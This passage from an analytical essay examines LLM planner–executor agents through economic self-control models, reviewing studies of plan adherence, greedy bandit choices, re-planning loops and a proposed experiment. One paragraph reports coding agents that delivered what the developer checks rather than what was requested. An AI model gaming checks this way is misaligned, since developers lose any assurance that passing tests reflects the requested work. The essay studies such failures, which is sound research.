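Only 31 of the original 96 cases remain, and some of those may be due to chance. Judging by the total number of runs, Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan but not the other settings. If an agent had a 25% chance of fixing a bug with or without the plan, it would fail three times with the plan and then succeed once without it about 11% of the time (0.75³ × 0.25).

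When Liu and colleagues read the remaining runs, they found that the agents with a plan had written incorrect reproduction tests and then got stuck trying to make their patches pass them. Without the plan, the same models skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Departing from the plan would therefore have helped, but these executors followed it, apparently without recognising that their tests were wrong. The second view depends on executors noticing such errors. Liu and colleagues also warn that the models may have seen these fixes during training, in which case skipping the test worked because the models remembered the answer.

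Harmless departures are common in Oota and colleagues' ALFWorld results. DeepSeek-V4 completed 48% of the tasks when it had a plan but kept the plan's structure in 27% of its runs, so at least 21% of its runs succeeded without keeping that structure. Those runs make up more than two fifths of its successes. For Qwen, the same calculation gives at least 30% of runs, or more than half of its successes.

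One of their published runs contains both a sensible departure and a pointless one. The task was to heat a tomato and throw it away, and the plan allowed starting at either the fridge or the countertop. The executor opened the fridge and then took a tomato from the countertop, which was reasonable if the fridge had none. It spent its remaining 16 recorded actions heating the tomato, opening and closing the microwave, and examining things, and never reached the bin.

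Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, looked at errors instead of departures. Their GPA (goal, plan, action) framework uses a separate language-model judge for each of several aspects of a run, such as plan quality, plan adherence and tool calling. They applied it to 117 runs of a research agent in which a manager plans and hands work to a search agent. Experts had already marked 570 errors in these runs, and Jia and colleagues' annotators assigned each error to one or more aspects according to its root cause.

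The annotators assigned 126 errors, or 22%, to plan adherence and only 31, or 5%, to plan quality. The experts had rated 74% of the adherence errors as high-impact, compared with 47% of all errors, so harmful departures tend to be serious. But the experts marked only errors, so the data exclude harmless and helpful departures and are little help in estimating how many departures are harmful.

A count by an automated judge would also need to be treated with caution. On the half of the runs that Jia and colleagues held back for testing, the adherence judge caught 89% of the adherence errors that human experts had labelled, but almost half of its flags matched none of those errors. Jia and colleagues think the judge's true precision is higher because the experts had missed some real errors.

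### Good plans that still fail

One way to remove the planner's mistakes is to give the executor a plan that people have checked. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, did this for 104 tasks on live websites. They turned experts' annotations of the key steps into short plans of about three subgoals each and corrected the wording by hand. GPT-5 nano completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. With the same plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%.

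If failures were independent, GPT-5 nano's result would mean it completed about 73% of subgoals. Most of the problems Aghzal and colleagues describe are failures to operate a website. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of its attempts to go directly to an address led to a page that didn't exist. When the model had to write out each action and its target, 34% of the actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it chose from a list of valid ones. This difference came from changing the interface, with the incentives and the plan unchanged, as the third view would predict.

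Stuck agents often fell back on a web search, and about one action in six took place outside the task's site. In these cases the executor had probably failed to carry out the planned step, though in a log it looks as if it abandoned the plan. GPT-5 nano also judged whether the agents had succeeded, including in its own runs, so the exact rates are uncertain.

DeepSeek-R1 had a similar problem in Liu and colleagues' study. When they removed reproduction from the plan, the model produced malformed tool calls in 349 runs, and repeated errors eventually ended those runs. Liu and colleagues speculate that training optimised the model for short-term reward. Even if that is true, these errors don't show the short-sightedness of Thaler and Shefrin's doer, because a tool call that the scaffold can't parse brings no immediate benefit either.

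Plans that models write for themselves give an executor more reason to depart. The plans GPT-5 nano wrote for itself in ordinary language averaged 5.5 subgoals instead of 3, and 29% of their steps matched nothing in the expert plan. Only 4% of the expert steps were missing, so the usual fault was too much detail. An executor would have been right to skip the superfluous steps, but it would then have failed on an all-or-nothing measure. Plans in a formal planning language were shorter, with 4.4 subgoals, and only 15% of their steps were unmatched.

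In Oota and colleagues' study, a language-model judge gave the ALFWorld plans of DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen about 2.8 out of 3 for quality, yet the executors broke the structure of about three quarters of the plans. The high ratings don't rule out bad plans as the reason, because the judge was given only the goal, the available tools and the plan. Its ratings couldn't reflect, for example, that a plan sent the executor to an empty fridge, which is the kind of fact that, on the second view, an executor learns on the way.

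### What the strongest models do

These studies all measured plan compliance in models smaller or older than the strongest ones of 2026. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes per step, and small improvements matter a great deal over a long plan. But greater reliability wouldn't necessarily remove departures that come from habit or from better information.

Stronger models still have distinct working habits. *ProgramBench* (2026) asked nine models to rebuild whole programs from scratch. GPT-5.4 used a median of 17 commands and typically wrote nearly all its code in a single turn, while Claude Opus 4.7 used a median of 157 and kept switching between exploring and writing. A plan that puts all the exploration first would probably suit GPT-5.4 better than Opus 4.7, but the study gave neither a plan. In 98.1% of runs, the agents chose to submit their work rather than exhaust their budget.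 This is some evidence against the version of the first view in which executors use too much of their budget, but it doesn't show whether they stopped too soon.

The result closest to the first view comes from a study in which agents worked from a specification rather than a plan. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild a data table as a reusable component in a different web framework. They concluded that coding agents deliver what the developer checks rather than what the developer requested. An executor that optimizes only for visible progress would behave this way, but so would one that had learned from training on test suites that passing the tests is the task.

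## Whether executors have short-sighted aims of their own

The first view assumes that an executor puts something immediate, such as visible progress, ahead of the success of the whole task. If the planner and executor share weights, this difference in aims would have to come from the executor's prompt, from the state of the task when it acts, or from training that shaped the model's actions more than its plans. There is little direct evidence for such a difference. The closest experiments are on models that work out the better action and then take another.

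### Calculating the right action and taking another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma2 models on a gambling problem called the multi-armed bandit. The model is given a set of coloured buttons, each giving random rewards around its own fixed average. It presses one button per step for 50 steps, with instructions to maximise the total reward. To do well, it has to try enough buttons to find a good one without wasting many presses on bad ones.

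A standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, gives each button a score and presses the button with the highest score. The score is the button's average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons pressed less often. In a common version, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number for that button. If one button has averaged 0.5 over ten presses and another 0.3 over two, their scores are about 1.2 and 1.9, so the rule picks the second. The rule tries every button once before repeating any.

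Schmied and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter model write out this rule, calculate the scores and then act on them. Its calculations pointed to the right button 87% of the time. But even when they did, the model pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58% it made what the researchers call a greedy choice, the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64%, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

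This result is hard to explain by missing information or a forgotten plan, because the model made the calculation and the choice close together in the same call. But a greedy choice is not necessarily an impatient one. When a button the model has already tried has the top score, the greedy choice and the right choice are the same, so the 58% can only come from steps where an untried button had the top score. The figure therefore measures reluctance to press untried buttons. A short-sighted doer would be reluctant if it expected an untried button to give a smaller reward on the next press, but so would a model that avoids uncertainty or one that has learned to repeat whatever has worked.

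A small example shows how little the language model would gain by being greedy. Suppose a familiar button always pays 0.5, and an unfamiliar one is equally likely to pay 0.9 every time or nothing every time. Trying the unfamiliar button sacrifices an average of 0.05 now. With 49 presses left afterwards, the trial adds an average of 0.2 to each, or 9.8 in total. In Fudenberg and Levine's model with a linear cost of self-control, the planner would enforce the trial unless that cost was more than 195 times the temptation of 0.05. If a language model doesn't try the unfamiliar button under these conditions, it seems more likely that no part of it takes future payoffs into account than that a far-sighted part found the cost of self-control too high.

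The smallest model's behaviour looks more like copying. When the researchers filled the context with repetitions of one button, the 2-billion-parameter model chose that button up to 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. With ten buttons, the two larger models tried 65% of them when they reasoned in writing first, but all three models tried only about 25% when they did not.

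Requiring the 27-billion-parameter model to try every button at the start brought its performance close to that of the UCB rule. In planner–doer terms, this requirement is a strict rule covering the few steps where the temptation lies. It would help a short-sighted model, but it would equally help one that fails to recognize the value of exploring.

### Later tests of the same gap

*PaperGuide* (2026) ran a similar test with three buttons and smaller models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct identified the right button in only 13.7% of steps, and pressed it in 41.6% of those steps. Pressing at random would have given 33%. PaperGuide-7B, a model for reading research papers, did somewhat better, at 16.5% and 50.3%. Both models got the calculation right so rarely that the test shows little about what they prefer.

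In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in a small maze where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. For each of 3,194 decisions, they estimated the model's position from its internal activations and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. Their belief–action gap is the value of the best move minus the value of the move taken, averaged over the positions where the model might be.

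Suppose the activations give an 80% chance that the model is in a cell where moving right is worth 1 and moving up is worth nothing, and a 20% chance that it is in a cell where the values are reversed. Moving right then has an expected value of 0.8 and moving up has an expected value of 0.2, so moving up leaves a gap of 0.6.

The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Both numbers depend on value estimates that, in held-out tests, predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Inaccurate estimates may therefore account for some of the gap and some of its fall.

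Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model walked into a wall, although it correctly reported in a separate query that the way was blocked. Temptation explains this poorly, since walking into a wall uses a move and gains nothing. The researchers say their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

Two of their other results cast some doubt on whether the model had a stable aim. Its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's move tended to follow the inserted text. A model like this may act on whatever its recent text supports. If so, an executor could depart from its plan because of a stray line in its reasoning. This would look like a preference for shortcuts only in runs where such lines happened to favour them.

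*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats the gap as a failure of execution and points out that an external program can run the algorithm the model has written. For the bandit, a few lines of code could press the button with the highest score. This is good practical advice, but it doesn't show why the model failed, because the program would override a short-sighted choice as well as a mistaken one.

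### When the plan permits the shortcut

An executor with short-sighted aims should readily follow a plan that lets it postpone or skip laborious work. Liu and colleagues gave their bug-fixing agents several such plans, and the results mostly count against the view that executors have such aims.

One plan put the quick step of patching the code before the slow step of writing a reproducing test, but Devstral-small wrote the test first anyway. Another plan left out reproduction, yet Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still included it in some runs. They did so less consistently than when they had no plan, so the plan had some influence.

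DeepSeek-V3 behaved more as the first view predicts. When the plan put patching first, it often went straight from reading to patching. But doing so also followed the plan, and the model mostly did the same without one. The change didn't hurt its performance either. It resolved 196 bugs instead of 191, a difference that Liu and colleagues found was within chance variation.

### Why answers about money are weak evidence

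Economists often measure people's impatience by asking them to choose between, say, $100 today and $120 in a month. Researchers can easily ask a language model the same question, but even a clear preference for the $100 would reveal little about how the model behaves as an executor.

The model receives no money and does not wait a month. Its training text probably includes many discussions of such questions, so its answer might reflect what people say about patience. A prompt that asks it to answer as a typical consumer could produce a different answer from one that asks for financial advice. An executor also faces a different kind of delay, because it uses a few calls or tokens now for a better chance of success later in the same run, and a model may not treat ten tool calls like ten days.

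The experiment by Schmied and colleagues raises a more basic doubt, because it showed that a model can calculate the right action and then take a different one in the same call. A model's stated choice between two sums of money is therefore an unreliable guide to what it would do with a file editor.

The bandit itself would make a better test of patience, because the model has to act and the delay is measured in steps. All of Schmied and colleagues' bandits lasted 50 steps, but a researcher could vary how many presses remain. In the two-button example, trying the unfamiliar button is worthwhile with two or more presses left but a mistake on the last press. A far-sighted model should therefore explore early and stop at the end, while a short-sighted one would behave the same way at both points.

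### How training could produce short-sighted aims

Training is the most plausible source of a short-sighted aim, but a reward that encourages shortcuts does not necessarily make an executor short-sighted. Suppose writing a reproducing test takes six actions and raises the chance of a correct patch from 70% to 75%. If training gives a reward of 1 for a correct patch and deducts k for each action, skipping the test gives a higher expected reward whenever k is above 0.05/6, or about 0.008. An executor that learned to skip the test would be pursuing the reward for the whole task, including the deduction for each action. A planner trained on the same reward would leave the test out of the plan, so the two would not conflict.

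The same is true of discounting. If a reward shrinks by a factor δ for each action needed to reach it, the test is worthwhile only when 0.75δ⁶ exceeds 0.70, so δ must be above roughly 0.989. At 0.98, an executor would learn to skip the test. But Strotz showed that exponential discounting like this never causes a person to reverse an earlier plan. If the planner learned with the same δ, it would agree with the executor.

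The planner and executor can have conflicting aims only if training rewards them differently. A developer might reward the planner when the task succeeds and the executor each time it finishes a step. The executor's objective would then cover only the current step, just as the doer's covers only the current period. One set of weights could learn both objectives if the prompts made clear which role the model was playing, so a planner and executor that share weights could still have different aims.

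An executor rewarded for passing tests may learn to neglect whatever the tests leave out, as Ma and colleagues' agents did. But a test that reproduces the bug usually makes the final tests easier to pass, so this reward gives the executor little reason to skip it.

Schmied and colleagues did vary the reward and measure greedy choices, although they were trying to reduce them. They fine-tuned the smaller Gemma2 models by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. In the bandit, training credited each press with all the rewards that followed it in the run, so it favoured presses that led to later rewards. The share of buttons that the 2-billion-parameter model tried fell at first, but after 30,000 updates it was about 12 percentage points higher than before training. They also report that the gap between calculating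 and acting narrowed, but they give no figure for this in their main text. They had measured the original gap on the 27-billion-parameter model, which they did not fine-tune.

The researchers then added a reward of 1 for each press of an untried button, and the share of buttons tried rose from 50% to 70%. This is good evidence that the training reward affects how readily a model explores, but not that the model became more patient, because the extra reward gave exploring an immediate benefit and so, in planner–doer terms, removed the temptation.

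Liu and colleagues did not vary any reward, so no comparable evidence supports their suggestion that optimisation for short-term reward explains DeepSeek-R1's failures. Their data also make it doubtful. The model made pervasive tool-calling errors in 413 runs when the only change to the plan was an added closing summary. A summary takes little effort and comes at the end, so an executor's neglect of the future would not explain these errors.

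### Whether early steps use up the budget

If the doer gets utility from using a shared budget, early executor calls should use too much of it and leave plans unfinished. Oota and colleagues report how often agents finished their plans when the scaffold took the executor through the steps. In ALFWorld, a simulated home with household tasks, each run was limited to 24 actions. Their table compares fixed lists of steps with trees of subgoals.

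| Plan | Model | Steps planned | Steps completed | Runs completing the plan (%) | Runs completing the task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 58.7 | 55.6 |
| Fixed list | Qwen3.6 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| Fixed list | Gemma-4 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 72.9 | 51.5 |
| Tree of subgoals | DeepSeek-V4 | 13.1 | 10.4 | 37.1 | 84.0 |
| Tree of subgoals | Qwen3.6 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 30.3 | 71.4 |
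| Tree of subgoals | Gemma-4 | 13.2 | 11.0 | 41.3 | 60.0 |

Many plans were unfinished, as predicted, but executors may not have been using too many actions. The trees were about twice as long as the lists but had the same limit of 24 actions, which left DeepSeek-V4 fewer than two actions per step with a tree and about four with a list. Longer plans would go unfinished more often even if every call were careful.

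An unfinished plan often did not mean a failed task either. If the last two columns describe the same runs, at least 47% of DeepSeek-V4's runs with a tree completed the task without completing the plan. The prompts told executors to stop once the task was done, so some of these runs probably ended with actions remaining. Conversely, at least 21% of Gemma-4's runs with a fixed list completed the plan but failed the task.

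On SWE-bench, the executor may have been following its instructions, although the results look more like overspending at first. DeepSeek-V4 completed an average of 1.4 out of 4.8 steps in its fixed plans, and it completed every step in only 1% of runs. Yet it repaired about 37% of the bugs with these plans, possibly because an early call carried out the whole repair under the heading of its own step. The prompt invited this, since it described the step as "a HINT, not a rigid script" and included an instruction to ignore it if the repair needed something else.

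Detecting overspending requires knowing how many actions each step used. Suppose a plan has six steps and the agent has 24 actions. In one run the first step takes 14 actions and the others need 3 each, so the agent finishes four steps. In another run every step needs 5, so the agent again finishes four. The first call may have overspent in the first run, while the plan in the second was too long. Oota and colleagues' appendices give tokens and model calls for each task, but not for each step of the plan, so their data cannot distinguish the two cases.

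Even budget use per step would be hard to interpret, because the first step in ALFWorld is often a search for an object, which may use a lot of the budget even if the executor isn't short-sighted. The prompt for fixed plans also refers to a separate budget for each step, which would limit how much an early call could use, whatever its aims.

### An experiment on temptation

The refundable charge for running tests, suggested under the third view, changes only the immediate payoff of a shortcut. A fuller version of that experiment could start from a saved run in which the agent has just opened the right file and the plan's next step is to write a test that reproduces the bug. The scaffold would restore the same repository and text each time, so the plan, context and available information would be identical.

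The prompt would then offer a bonus for patching immediately, set at 10 points in some runs and 90 in others. Both numbers have two digits, so the prompts should be practically the same length. In half of the runs the agent would keep the bonus. In the other half the scaffold would subtract it at the end, and the prompt would say so in advance. The three kinds of executor should respond differently when the bonus rises from 10 to 90:

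| Executor | If it keeps the bonus | If the bonus is subtracted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, and values points | More shortcuts | More shortcuts |
| Far-sighted, and values points | More shortcuts | No change |
| Departs through error or habit | No change | No change |

The runs where the agent keeps the bonus are necessary to check whether points affect the executor's choices at all. If it ignored the bonus in both conditions, the experiment would show only that they did not.

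A large bonus might also look like a hint that the developer wants a quick patch, and a well-informed executor would then be right to take it. The prompt should therefore explain that the amounts are random. An executor that misunderstood the subtraction would also appear short-sighted, so the researcher should ask the model in a separate call what the final total would be after each choice. The bandit results show that a correct answer would not prove the executor used this knowledge when it acted, but a wrong answer would be a reason to discard the run.

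The planner should also have to choose whether to keep the reproducing test in the plan, given the same files and the same bonus. If it dropped the test as often as the executor skipped it, both roles would have the same weakness and would not conflict. A far-sighted planner and a short-sighted executor would differ most when the bonus was large and the scaffold subtracted it at the end.

The experiment would need about 350 independent runs in each condition to detect a rise in shortcuts from 30% to 40%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding the effect. That is fewer than the 497 bugs on which Liu and colleagues ran each of their settings.

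Points are an artificial temptation, however, and an executor that ignored them might still respond to signs of progress. A second version could replace the bonus with a progress bar. Patching would move the bar by a tenth in some runs and by half in others, while the work remaining stayed the same. The bar would be closer to the visible progress that an executor wants, according to the first view, but it would be harder to rule out that the executor had used the bar to estimate how much work was left.

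## When re-planning helps and when it becomes a loop

Re-planning lets an agent replace a plan that no longer suits the task, but it takes at least one more model call, and the new plan may be worse. An agent that re-plans too rarely carries out steps that have become pointless. If it re-plans too readily, it can use up its budget writing new plans for a step that its executor cannot perform.

### When a planner should change its mind

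An economic planner with stable preferences revises its plan only when it learns something. Suppose the plan is to write a test that reproduces the bug at step 6, and the first five steps go as expected. The test is still as useful as it was at the start, so the economic planner keeps it. Strotz's successive selves might drop it at step 5, because each gives extra weight to whatever is close in time, and the effort of writing the test is now close.

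A language model that revises its plan without new information has not necessarily changed its preferences. It can write two different plans in response to the same prompt, and it may notice a mistake on a second look that it missed the first time.

Some new information is about the executor instead of the task. Ali (2011), in *Learning Self-Control*, studies an economic planner that doesn't know how weak its doer's self-control is and has to learn this from the doer's behaviour. In each period the planner either forces the doer to do something worthwhile, such as exercising, or lets it choose. The activity has a benefit b and a cost s, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and becomes known only after the planner has decided. The planner wants the activity done whenever s is below b, but the doer does it only when s is below θb, where θ, between 0 and 1, measures the doer's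 self-control.

Forcing the activity is worth b − 1/2 on average, and leaving the doer free is worth θb²(1 − θ/2). If b is 0.75, forcing is worth 0.25, while leaving the doer free is worth 0.278 with a strong doer (θ = 0.9) and 0.18 with a weak one (θ = 0.4). The economic planner should therefore leave the strong doer free and force the weak one.

Suppose the economic planner is 80% sure that its doer is strong, and the doer then lapses once. A strong doer lapses 32.5% of the time and a weak one 70%, so the planner's confidence falls to 65%. Giving the doer freedom is then worth 0.244, slightly less than forcing the activity. A planner that considered only the current period would start forcing and never stop, because strong and weak doers behave identically when they have no choice. A more patient planner would accept more lapses to learn which type of doer it has, but Ali proves that even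 a patient planner sometimes ends up permanently forcing a strong doer. A planner that mistakenly gives a weak doer freedom eventually corrects the mistake, because the doer keeps lapsing.

Partial commitments avoid the problem. In Ali's example, the economic planner can pay a sum in advance and receive a prize whenever the doer does the activity. A prize of (1 − θ)b makes the doer do the activity exactly when the economic planner would want it to. The doer still has a choice, so the economic planner can keep learning from its behaviour how strong the doer is. Ali finds that learning also succeeds in a standard savings model, where the economic planner can guarantee some saving by buying assets that are hard to sell.

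A scaffold that permits only the planned step has the same drawback as full commitment, because its logs don't show what the executor would have done if allowed to depart from the plan. A developer can avoid this problem more easily than the planner in Ali's economic model can, by permitting departures in a small random share of runs or on test tasks where a lapse does no harm. Someone also has to pass on what is learned to later runs, because the re-planner keeps no memory between them.

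Ali points out that learning is slower when a person is uncertain about both their self-control and the payoffs of their actions. A re-planner has a similar problem when a step is not done, because the failure could come from either the executor or the step itself.

### What triggers a re-plan

An agent can re-plan because it has observed something new, because a step has failed, or because a set number of steps has passed.

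Re-planning on new observations is closest to what an economic planner would do. In the invoice example, the executor reads in a comment that a script generates the file, and the re-planner moves the fix to the template. This works only if the executor identifies the comment as relevant and includes it in its summary. Otherwise, the re-planner has no information that would change the plan.

A failed step is easier for the scaffold to detect because the command returns an error. But the error often doesn't show whether the plan or the executor was at fault, and a bad plan can proceed without any errors. For example, editing the generated invoice file would succeed, but the next build would erase the fix.

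An agent that re-plans on a fixed schedule doesn't have to judge what matters. Plan-and-Act re-plans after every action, and CloudWeGo's agent calls its re-planner after every step of the plan. But such an agent spends compute on many re-plans that change nothing, and every re-plan could spoil a good plan.

### How often to re-plan

The best schedule depends on how quickly plans go out of date. Suppose a re-plan costs k, the world changes with a small probability q at each step, and each step taken under a stale plan loses L. An agent that re-plans every n steps pays k/n per step for re-planning. A change is equally likely at any of the n steps and spoils the ones after it, which is (n − 1)/2 steps on average. The total cost per step is therefore about

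k/n + qL(n − 1)/2,

which is lowest when n is about √(2k/(qL)). With k = 1, q = 0.02 and L = 1, the best interval is 10 steps.

| Steps between re-plans | Cost of re-planning per step | Loss from stale plans per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Halving or doubling the best interval raises the cost by only about a quarter, so a rough estimate of q is good enough. Re-planning at every step costs more than five times as much as the best schedule. Because of the square root, an agent in a world that changes four times as often should re-plan only twice as often.

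An agent that can recognise changes does much better than one that re-plans on any schedule. If it re-planned immediately after every change and at no other time, it would lose 0.02 per step. If it also re-planned by mistake after one in ten steps where nothing had changed, it would lose about 0.12, which is still less than 0.19. But it must not miss many changes, because without a schedule a missed change can leave the plan stale for the rest of the run.

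The formula suits a live website better than a code repository, where little changes except through the agent's own edits. A plan for a repository is more likely to be wrong from the start because the planner hadn't read the files. The agent then gets most of its new information early, so re-planning once after the first few files may be more useful than re-planning on a regular schedule.

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) reports an early test of this trade-off in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where opportunities to score appear and disappear while the agent is acting. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering it, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed quickly.

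The cost model behaves the same way. With L still at 1, a re-plan cost of 0.2, and five-step plans, finishing each plan before reconsidering has a lower cost as long as the world changes on fewer than 8% of steps.

The formula leaves out the risk that a language model may replace a good plan with a bad one. If one re-plan in 20 did damage of 20, this would add 1 to k on average and lengthen the best interval from 10 steps to 14. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) takes this risk into account. In its framework, an agent should plan only when the expected improvement outweighs both the computation required and the instability that excessive re-planning causes. In its experiments, agents trained to decide when to plan outperformed agents that didn't plan.

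### How a loop starts

A loop can start when the re-planner attributes the executor's failure to the plan. Suppose again that the reproducing test needs a database that the agent's environment lacks. The executor reports that it couldn't run the test. The re-planner decides that the test was a poor choice and asks for a different one, which needs the same database. The executor can't run that one either, so the re-planner asks for a third. Each new plan looks reasonable, but they all fail because the database is missing.

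A single failure is often more likely to come from the executor than from the plan. Suppose 10% of planned steps are wrong and always fail, while the executor fails by accident on 30% of the correct ones. After one failure, the chance that the step itself is wrong is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 27%. It rises to 55% after two failures and 80% after three. An agent in this position should try the same step again before it re-plans.

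This calculation assumes that attempts are independent. If the executor can't perform the step at all, it will fail every time even though the plan is right, and each failure will raise the re-planner's estimate of the probability that the plan is wrong. A new plan then helps only if it happens to avoid the step.

A retry limit caps the number of attempts wasted on a step the executor can't perform. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of success on half of all steps and no chance on the other half. After one failure on a step, the next attempt has a 17% chance of success, which falls to 10% after two failures and 6% after three. If completing the step is worth 12 times as much as an attempt costs, a third attempt is worthwhile but a fourth is not.

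The limit stops the loop but gives the re-planner no information about what went wrong. Aghzal and colleagues recommend letting the executor signal that it is uncertain, or that the plan doesn't match what it observes, instead of requiring it to produce another action every time. If the executor in the database example reported that the database was missing, the re-planner would have a reason to stop requesting tests that need one.

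Executors can also get into loops without a re-planner. In the same study of web agents, 10.4% of failures came from an agent repeating one action more than three times. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated itself the most of the three models, which Aghzal and colleagues interpret as a sign that it used feedback less. Most runs failed even with plans that people had checked, so a re-planner that attributed every failure to the plan would often have been wrong.

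### Re-planning without an executor

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests re-planning on its own. Nobody carries out the plans, so a re-planner cannot mistake an execution failure for a bad plan. The benchmark has 307 household tasks with hidden constraints, which a model learns about only when its plan breaks them. A model that proposes ironing a suit might learn that the house has no iron. If it then proposes another hot tool, it might learn that the user is worried about high heat. In the main test, each task has about 20 constraints on the available tools and 22 on what the user will accept.

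A plan that met every constraint also had to pass language-model judges, which rated its safety and whether it would work. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | Final plan met all constraints (%) | Also passed the judges (%) | Repeated violations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6 | 67.8 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 67.8 | 42.4 | 1.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.0 | 35.5 | 1.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.2 | 34.5 | 0.38 |
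| Qwen3-32B | 80.1 | 17.9 | 0.80 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro met the constraints slightly more often than GPT-5 but passed the judges about half as often. Its revisions satisfied the objections to earlier plans but didn't produce a good way to do the task. GPT-5, the best of the ten models, is more than a year old, so newer models might well do better.

Loops were fairly common. On average across the ten models, 18% of runs stopped early because the model proposed two plans in a row that broke only constraints it had already encountered. This stopping rule seems better than a cap on rounds, such as the ten rounds in CloudWeGo's sample program, because it doesn't cut off an agent that is still encountering new constraints.

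Forgetting explains only some of the failures. When the researchers listed every known constraint in the prompt on each turn, the share of runs that met all the constraints typically rose by 5 to 15 percentage points. But the share that also passed the judges rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models in this experiment. Most of the difficulty apparently lay in finding a plan that worked within the constraints.

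Revision could also undo earlier progress. The researchers gave four models up to six more turns to fix weaknesses that the judges had found. The share of plans passing every test rose by around 10%, but the share meeting the constraints fell by roughly 20% for the two proprietary models and 40% for the two open ones. Liu, Qian and colleagues suggest that the models prioritized the latest feedback over older constraints. This resembles a Strotz self that overweights whatever is near, but a tendency to attend to recent text is a simpler explanation, because the models gained nothing sooner by ignoring the older constraints.

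The most accurate models also discovered the most new constraints per turn, with correlations of about 0.9 across the ten models, possibly because they tried more varied plans after each rejection. If so, a re-planner that makes only small changes to a rejected plan is more likely to get stuck.

### One re-plan after a failure

Aghzal and colleagues tested re-planning with an executor on live websites. If a subgoal failed after several attempts, the model decided whether it could save the plan. If it could, it wrote the next subgoals from the current page. Otherwise, it wrote a new plan. They allowed one re-plan per task. Re-planning substantially raised the share of subgoals completed and of tasks solved, although Gemini 2.5 Flash gained little.

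The revised plans were less like the experts' plans than the originals were. For plans in ordinary language, the share of expert steps with an exact match fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, and the share of the model's steps that matched no expert step rose from 29.4% to 35%. For plans in a formal planning language, exact matches fell from 67.7% to 59%, and the share of expert steps missing from the plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Aghzal and colleagues think the new plans worked better because the agent had explored the site before writing them. This fits the view that planner and executor disagree mainly because they have different information.

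However, re-planning also gave the agent another attempt. Retrying the old plan might have raised the success rate too, and the comparison doesn't show by how much.

Oota and colleagues measured the effect of repetition on the household tasks of ALFWorld. With trees of subgoals, DeepSeek-V4 solved 84% of the tasks in a single run and 96.3% when given three retries. Qwen3.6 improved from 71.4% to 89.6%, and Gemma-4 from 60% to 81.3%. Retrying alone produced these large gains, but if the attempts had been independent, even three attempts in total would have solved 99.6%, 97.7% and 93.6% of the tasks, respectively. The shortfall suggests that some tasks fail for a reason that persists across attempts, in which case further retries would be mostly wasted.

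### A fixed plan against a revisable one

Oota and colleagues also provide the most direct comparison between following a plan and revising it. In their scaffold, the executor followed either a fixed plan or one that a re-planner could revise after any step. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the revisable plan first.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
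| ALFWorld | 63.3 / 55.6 | 66.2 / 55.0 | 55.0 / 51.5 |
| Mind2Web | 5.3 / 4.8 | 3.2 / 3.6 | 11.4 / 14.7 |
| SWE-bench | 39.5 / 37.2 | 23.9 / 30.3 | 17.0 / 24.7 |
| WebArena | 38.9 / 37.2 | 31.5 / 36.4 | 36.4 / 29.0 |

The revisable plan did better in seven of the twelve comparisons, including all three on ALFWorld. One would expect revision to help there, because the planner has no information about where the objects are until the executor has looked for them.

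On SWE-bench, revision had less to add because the prompt for the fixed plan told the executor to treat each step as a hint, so it could already respond to what it found in the code. Still, revision appears to have lowered Qwen's and Gemma's scores by 6 to 8 points. The two models may have replaced adequate plans with poor ones, an instability that *Learning When to Plan* warns about. DeepSeek-V4 did slightly better with revision on every benchmark, but outside ALFWorld its gains were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

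On ALFWorld the revisable plans were also shorter, averaging about four steps while the fixed ones averaged about six, so revision may not be the only cause of the other differences between them.

Every ALFWorld run with a revisable plan completed all the plan's steps, yet DeepSeek-V4 failed 37% of the tasks, Qwen 34% and Gemma 45%. A re-planner can always make a plan achievable by removing whatever the executor hasn't done. Plan compliance is therefore a poor measure for agents that re-plan, unless the researcher compares the run with the original plan or checks that each revision was justified.

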